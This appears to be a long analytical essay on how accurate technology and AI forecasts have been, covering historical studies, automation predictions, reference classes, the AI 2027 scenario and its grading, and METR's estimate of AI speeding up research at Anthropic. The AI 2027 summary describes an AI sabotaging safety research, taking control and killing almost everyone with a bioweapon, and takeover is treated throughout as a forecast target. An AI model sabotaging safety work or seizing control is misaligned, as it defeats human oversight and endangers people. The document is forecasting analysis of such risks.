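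*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports by far the best results. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 forecasts for the year 2020, taken from five sources, one of them a novel. Each forecast was scored from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

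| Study | How far ahead the forecasts looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years | 16 of 47 (34%) |
| Mullins | 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 (33%) |
| Mullins | More than 20 years | 94 of 260 (36%) |
| Albright | 33 years | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 years | 76%, with partial credit |

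The military forecasts were judged by an easier test. A forecast was entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, offered the technology for sale or used it, even experimentally. It still counted as entirely true if the technology arrived fifteen years early, which would have been a miss under Fye's rule. The scientists gave their scores by mid-2018, before the 2020 deadline. This could have lowered the scores for technologies still in development, but also raised them for the few forecasts that something, such as a laser weapon, would not be available by 2020. Nobody counted the important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

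For AI, the equivalent of that easy test is whether one laboratory has a system that can do a certain kind of work. Predictions of takeover and 99% unemployment are about AI's effects on the world, which forecasters have been worse at predicting. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. In Mullins's sample, 17 of 91 forecasts about the economy were hits, the worst result for any subject.

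Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins study for a philanthropic foundation, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) that it is hard to learn much from such research. He argues that many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. He adds that few forecasters said how confident they were, and that it is usually impossible to tell how difficult their forecasts were. This matters because anyone can achieve a high hit rate by predicting the obvious. Fye and Mullins compared their forecasters with random guessing, but Muehlhauser didn't find those comparisons convincing.

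Most of this evidence concerns forecasts of ten years or more, but the claims about AI cover the next one to four years. The closest match in the table is Fye's 38–39%, which covers forecasts of one to five years and of six to ten. The State of AI Report, an annual review whose authors grade their own one-year forecasts, has a hit rate of 53% on 59 forecasts since 2018, and at least two of the misses came true later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on politics and economics declined toward chance when they looked three to five years ahead instead of one or two. Muehlhauser notes that this decline was smaller than he had assumed from the usual descriptions of it. Shorter-range forecasts do better, but a confident prediction about the next four years could still easily be wrong.

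### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human thinking. They reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance. The predictions often differed by fifty years. More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too distant for them to be proved wrong during their career. All 15 predictions whose dates had already passed were wrong.

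The paper also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, a widely repeated finding that rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala took a column in their spreadsheet to show whether each person was an expert, when it actually recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working specifically on human-level AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they suggest that the people most committed to the goal expected it sooner.

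Today's predictions for 2028 to 2030 don't fit the old pattern, because the people making them will soon find out whether they were right. That removes one reason to doubt the predictions, but it doesn't show that the dates are correct. Researchers have also been too optimistic about how much AI would advance over very short periods. In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, the organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined this prediction and four other famous ones in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

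Armstrong and Sotala argued that these predictions fail partly because experts judge best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and nobody gets feedback on the arrival of a machine that has never existed. They also distinguished "grind", which is progress through a lot of familiar work, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well, as project managers do, but have little idea when an insight will come. A forecast that extends a trend to superhuman AI therefore needs an argument that grind is enough, and in 2012 many forecasters gave none. People who expect superhuman AI by 2030 still often disagree with those who don't about whether grind is enough.

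### Predictions that machines would do human work

The closest precedent for today's claims came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. Simon also expected workers to stay employed by moving into whatever they did best compared with machines, and he was right that people would still have work. Even so, people often cite his prediction as a failed forecast of mass unemployment.

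In 1964, a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery were creating "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor", and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. US unemployment averaged about 5% that year and fell to 3.5% in 1969, and the number of Americans with jobs has since more than doubled. The committee gave no deadline, so the prediction can't be said to have strictly failed, but they thought the change had already begun, and six decades of growing employment are strong evidence against that.

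In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". They judged 70 occupations by hand, with help from machine-learning researchers, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear, but most retellings left this out. The first decade ended in 2023 with more Americans in work than at the start, and the second runs until 2033. The order in which they expected jobs to become automatable also looks doubtful. They gave applications software developers only about a 4% chance of being automatable, but programming became one of the first kinds of office work that AI did on a large scale.

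At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. Both periods have passed. AI equals or beats radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but the United States still had too few radiologists in 2025, when its training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and advise other doctors, so they would still have much of their job to do even if AI read scans better than they do.

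The most precisely dated promises have been about driverless cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that "you can count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience them, which meant 2017 at the latest. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services in 2021. It closed the company developing the technology in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each.

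Brin's prediction was the most accurate. Google's project became the company Waymo, which gave members of the public rides with a safety driver in 2017 and opened a driverless service to everyone in Phoenix in 2020. His prediction came true only if rides with a safety driver count. By 2026, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but most people who drove for a living in 2012 could still have found driving work.

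In most of these cases, the technology arrived later than predicted, and people kept their jobs after machines could do part of the work. This history is a reason to expect a delay between capable AI and full labour replacement. It is weaker evidence about how long the delay will last, because none of these machines could learn the new jobs that displaced workers moved into.

### Experts who dismissed a technology too soon

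On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and, by some accounts the next morning, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and ran the first one in December 1942. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

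The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used these stories to argue that nobody should bet their life on an expert's dismissal. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, accepts that conclusion but finds the stories less clear than they sound. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a solution, so it helped to make itself wrong. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he answered "ten percent", and a forecaster who gives 10% to many events should expect some of them to happen. We know of Wright's prediction only because he recounted it in 1908, after its failure had made it a good anecdote.

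Aird's more general objection is that people found these cases by looking for failures. A determined search would turn up a handful of failures whether experts were right 99% or 1% of the time, so a handful is almost no evidence of how often experts err. The same objection applies to the predictions by Simon, Hinton and Musk, which are famous partly because they failed.

A commenter on Aird's post replied that Aird's version of the Rutherford story is even more alarming, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his own dismissal would lead to the discovery. Another argued that Fermi's 10% estimate doesn't vindicate him, because he had thought a chain reaction probably impossible less than four years before he produced one, which shows how little of the crucial information even the best expert had. Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi objected at the time that 10% is not remote if the outcome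 might kill you.

In May 2014, Wired magazine asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, when a computer would beat a top professional without being given a head start. He said he didn't like to make predictions, but guessed ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years later, in March 2016.

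Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change, in the only broad comparison of the two. Someone who says that nothing dramatic will happen by 2030 is also making a forecast, and the historical record gives no reason to consider it more reliable just because it predicts no change.

### Choosing the reference class

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to turn a record of successes and failures into a probability for the next attempt. *Laplace's rule* is

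(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

Laplace's rule follows from assuming, before seeing any results, that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a run of failures never produces a probability of zero. Someone who has failed a driving test three times has a raw success rate of 0%, but the rule gives the fourth attempt a 1 in 5 chance of success.

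Predictions of takeover and of full labour replacement share the premise that, by the end of 2030, AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Three of the studies above supply a possible reference class for that premise.

| Reference class | Successes | Trials | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of human-level AI due by 2012 (Armstrong and Sotala) | 0 | 15 | 1/17 = 5.9% |
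| Technology forecasts of ten years or more (Mullins) | 47 | 128 | 48/130 = 36.9% |
| Military information technology by 2020 (Kott and Perconti, counting scores above one half) | 32 | 38 | 33/40 = 82.5% |

The answer changes from 6% to 83% depending on the class used, although the formula and the claim stay the same. A sceptic will prefer the first class because it contains predictions of almost the same event. A supporter can reply that those forecasters had no working systems to extrapolate from, and that AI in 2026 is more like the military technologies, which followed trends people could already measure. The sceptic might answer that improving a drone's sensors is a far smaller step than building a machine that surpasses experts at nearly everything.

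Laplace's rule also fits the first class poorly because it assumes that trials are independent, like coin tosses. The 15 predictions all failed for the same reason, that human-level AI did not exist by 2012. Until it exists, every such prediction will fail when its deadline passes, however many people make one. If we count the 15 failures as a single trial, the rule gives 1/3, or 33%. The evidence is worth somewhere between one and 15 independent trials, so this class alone is compatible with any probability from 6 to 33%.

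The middle class is the broadest, and its 37% is close to Fye's result for forecasts of one to ten years. That figure is a reasonable starting probability for an ordinary technology forecast. Human-level AI is much more ambitious than most forecasts in that class, so its starting probability should probably be lower, though the first class doesn't justify one near zero. The probabilities for takeover and full labour replacement should start lower still, because each requires human-level AI and then several other developments. Because these starting points are so uncertain, evidence about current AI systems should count for much more than the choice of class.

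### Why nobody can record a correct extinction prediction

None of these classes contains an extinction. A record of failed predictions of the end of the world arguably can't show how reliable the method behind them was, because anyone alive to examine the record must be looking at failures. Suppose one method is right half the time and another is right 1% of the time, and someone has made ten predictions using one of the two, but we don't know which. All ten have failed. The chance of ten failures is about 0.1% with the first method and about 90% with the second. That would ordinarily favour the second by more than 900 to 1, but if this argument is right, the record favours neither.

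Philosophers disagree about whether to ignore humanity's survival when judging how large past dangers were. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all the expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By analogy, humanity's long survival may be evidence that the past dangers were small. The argument for ignoring survival is stronger for people who accept that they could only ever have found themselves in a surviving world than for people who think that being alive at all needs explaining.

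Even if survival counts in full, it is weak evidence about the risk from AI. By an extension of Laplace's rule, something that has not happened in *n* years has a 4/(*n* + 5) chance of happening in the next four. If *n* is the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed, the chance is about 0.001%. If it is the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the chance is 5%. If it is the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chance is 44%, but with so short a record, that number mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. The 0.001% figure is a sensible guide to the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have threatened people throughout those 300,000 years, but not to the risk from advanced AI, because almost all of those years passed without any AI.

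People who survived an AI takeover could report it, so survivorship bias distorts the record of takeover predictions less than the record of extinction predictions. The takeover record is still uninformative because until very recently no AI had any chance of taking over.

Failed predictions can still discredit the method behind them, especially when the method also predicts something that people would survive. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, calculated from the Bible that believers would rise to heaven amid great earthquakes on 21 May 2011, and that the world would end on 21 October. By 22 May the method had clearly failed, and the survivorship problem does not excuse it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Billions would have survived to confirm his prediction. Famine killed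 far fewer people than he predicted, largely because farmers adopted more productive crops, which Ehrlich had expected to come too late.

Camping's arithmetic has nothing in common with the arguments of Christiano or Jurkovic, so its failure is no evidence against them. Ehrlich, however, extrapolated a real trend and underestimated how people would respond to it. A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI by extrapolating the growth of its abilities and assuming that developers and governments will do nothing about the dangers. Jurkovic avoids this mistake by making his 50% estimate conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

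## How recent AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts made since 2022 resemble today's claims more closely than most older forecasts do, because they concern the same kind of AI system. Enough of their target dates have passed to compare them with events. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, while the leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

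Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

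Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
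| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both much worse than a constant forecast of 50%. But the four misses largely had the same cause: language models improved faster than either group expected.

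The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

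Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who habitually expects little change can therefore earn a good overall score and still be badly wrong about AI. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on superforecasters here, but the tournament doesn't show whom to rely on instead. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-run risk. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

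A later survey asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so a sceptic might have expected their forecasts to be far too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with events:

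| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

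Respondents predicted test scores fairly well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected much more public concern than there was. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. One year of test scores therefore gave little evidence about which group is right about 2030.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Todd had also underestimated it in a March 2025 article, which critics accused of repeating AI executives' hype. Company leaders were the main exception. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months.

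### An executive's forecast that was too fast

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. About seven months later, Greenblatt checked the 90% prediction in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), charitably reading it as a claim about Anthropic alone. Across the company, AI was writing roughly 50% of the code that engineers added to shared systems, though on a minority of teams it was writing about 90%. Counting single-use scripts would have brought the company-wide figure closer to 90%, but few people would have understood Amodei to mean those.

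Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, he said this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". News articles repeated the stronger statement. Greenblatt concluded that people should not put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even about his own company, unless a more careful publication supports them.

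Greenblatt took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance within six months, and he himself expected it to take 9 to 15 months. He estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one *bit*, a modest win on a single question. This means he gave a little over twice as much probability to what happened. If Amodei gave a 35% chance that the forecast would miss, Greenblatt gave more than 70%.

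Todd's finding suggests a rough correction for such statements: multiply the stated time by a number between one and three. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in about two years, which this correction turns into a range from early 2027 to early 2031. But the correction is based on short-range predictions and may not hold over several years.

Since 2022, AI forecasts have erred in both directions, and those about AI's abilities have mostly predicted progress later than it came. This contradicts the popular argument that forecasts for 2030 must be too optimistic because AI forecasts always have been. If all past forecasts had been too optimistic, it would make sense to move every new one later. Because the errors have gone both ways, forecasters should widen their ranges instead. For example, someone whose range for superhuman AI runs from 2029 to 2034 should give more weight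 to 2045, but also to 2027.

### *AI 2027* and its grading

*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent forecast to include human extinction by 2030, and the dates of its earliest predictions have already passed. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the earlier story got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

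Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Until the end of 2026, AI mainly gets better at coding and begins to speed up AI research. In early 2027 it comes close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading American company's model. AI then improves itself so fast that by the end of the year it far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. The company's staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

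The scenario has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI spreads through the company and the government, and in 2028 robots begin building more robots. By 2030 AI controls nearly everything, and it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, and people survive. Lifland agreed that humanity needs good luck in the second ending.

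Most of the *AI 2027* team thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the date partly because changing it would have meant rewriting much of the story. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

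In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. The overall pace of about 65% depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate the result.

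The scenario scored lowest on how much AI speeds up AI research, the category that matters most for its later events. In a discussion at the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed to the 17% score in this category. One of the scenario's authors replied that the score was low mostly because the team had since reduced its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% may partly reflect a different set of questions. The group judged the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate, and the section on the middle of the year to be less accurate. In the mid-2026 section, the Chinese government merges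 the country's AI projects and gives chips a very high priority, and the group thought it would have heard if this had happened. Its largest error was about public attention. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the group felt that AI had become much more prominent.

If the scenario ran at 75% of its original speed, human extinction would come in 2031 or 2032 instead of 2030. The predictions whose dates have passed are about revenue, computing power and coding, and their accuracy is little evidence of whether AI would turn against people or whether anyone could stop it.

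FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind *AI 2027* before publication and expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. Its forecasters' median date for a *superhuman coder*, an AI better and much faster than the best engineer at an AI company, was 2032. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) described an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events. In the scenario, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had developed hacking skills in the same way. Anthropic then restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as the fictional company keeps a dangerous model to itself.

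Other parallels are looser. In May 2027 of the scenario, officials sideline individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the US defence secretary declared all of Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the order. The dispute fits FutureSearch's own prediction of friction with government about as well as it fits the scenario. Any long story will resemble some real events if people look for similarities, and FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many details were right. It moved its median only from 2032 to 2031.

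### How the authors changed their minds

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their forecasts for years, so their changes of mind are unusually easy to follow. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they now define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The entries up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which reconstructed some early entries from partial records.

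| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers overstated how much later the January 2026 forecasts were, because they compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years since the original publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

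The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that it doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. He was also so impressed by the new Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

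In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier again. The group also announced that from then on its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so they are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report on Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, they all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

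They inferred from METR's report that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. In their February grading, AI's contribution to research had been the weakest category. Either that contribution grew enormously in nine months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

### What the revisions show

Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but beforehand they should expect the possible changes to average out to zero. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and a test result is due next month. A good result would raise the probability to 50%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent only if the chance of a good result is one in three, because 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 20% = 30%. If the forecaster thinks good and bad results are equally likely, next month's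 probability will be 35% on average, so the forecast should already be 35%.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to the median date, which can move predictably without any error by the forecaster. If something has a 10% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about six and a half years away, so each year without the event moves the median one year later. But in the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years, far more than the passage of time explains.

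He has tended to move his forecast in the same direction several times in a row. Counting a few small changes that the table leaves out, he moved it earlier four times up to 2022, later four times from February 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier three times. He reversed direction only twice in ten opportunities. If each direction were a fair coin toss, two or fewer reversals would occur about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence that he reacts too slowly, since several of the 2025 changes came close together and may have been one change recorded in stages.

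Every median Kokotajlo has recorded since November 2020 fell in 2030 or earlier, so for six years he has given AGI by the end of 2030 roughly even odds or better. Lifland, whose median was 2060 in 2021, has changed his view far more.

Forecasters can also change their probabilities too much. If a forecaster's changes average zero whatever came before, the expected sum of their squares, from a starting probability *p* until the question is resolved, is *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. Falling from 50% to 30% and returning to 50% adds 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, so about three such round trips reach the expected total. A forecaster may exceed this total on one question by bad luck, but someone who does so on many questions is overreacting to news.

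When a few months of evidence move a median by years, the earlier range was probably too narrow. The AI Futures Project had a direct sign of this in November, when it inferred a large acceleration from METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given an acceleration that large a probability of under 4%. This could be chance, but it should also reduce confidence in the model. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that the probability of such an acceleration was 40% if it was and 4% if it wasn't. The acceleration then raises the probability that the model was badly wrong from 10% to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.036), or about 53%. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion, and the inference from METR's report may also be mistaken.

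The authors had allowed for errors in their model mainly by forecasting later dates than it did. In August, Lifland moved his forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, an adjustment that had worked well for him in 2025. A third author, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly for the same reason. If the authors' reading of METR's report is right, the model's dates were too late.

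Other forecasters also lengthened their timelines and then shortened them. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged fast timelines less likely because progress that year had not been unusually fast. By 2026 he was revising toward faster timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two new models significantly exceeded his expectations, and that their successor did so again after he had adjusted for the first surprise. Because all these forecasters watch the same models and many of the same tests, their agreement in late 2026 is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

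Observers disagree about whether the November changes were too late or too large. Mowshowitz thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He also worried that some were now overcorrecting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, wrote that people were updating too quickly and called their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He had at first endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with doing so within weeks. If people have reacted too slowly, their forecasts should keep moving to earlier dates during 2027. If they have overreacted, many forecasts should move back to later dates, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did in 2025.

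## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Nearly every forecast that puts takeover or full labour replacement before 2030 assumes that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) explains why. If 2025 trends continued, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, which could easily mean the early 2030s. But in some economic models, many years of progress could take only months once AI automates AI research.

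Suppose, for illustration, that at the end of 2026 AI is eight years from matching top experts at virtually all mental work if progress continues at the old pace. It would then get there at the end of 2034. If AI doubles the pace at the start of 2027 and the pace then stays constant, it gets there at the end of 2030. If the pace is twice the old one in 2027, four times in 2028 and eight times in 2029, it gets there around the end of March 2029. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the pace has risen and whether it is still rising.

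The only direct measure of the pace of AI progress is how quickly successive models improve. Trials and surveys of people who work with AI measure how much more productive it makes them, and tests on research tasks measure which parts of the job AI can do. Both help establish whether AI is causing faster progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace of AI research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training runs, headcount and AI use.

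METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and gave the recent trend as about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9, METR's estimate of the speed-up, gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

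| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with their models misleading.

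METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. This matches the factor the AI Futures Project inferred. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

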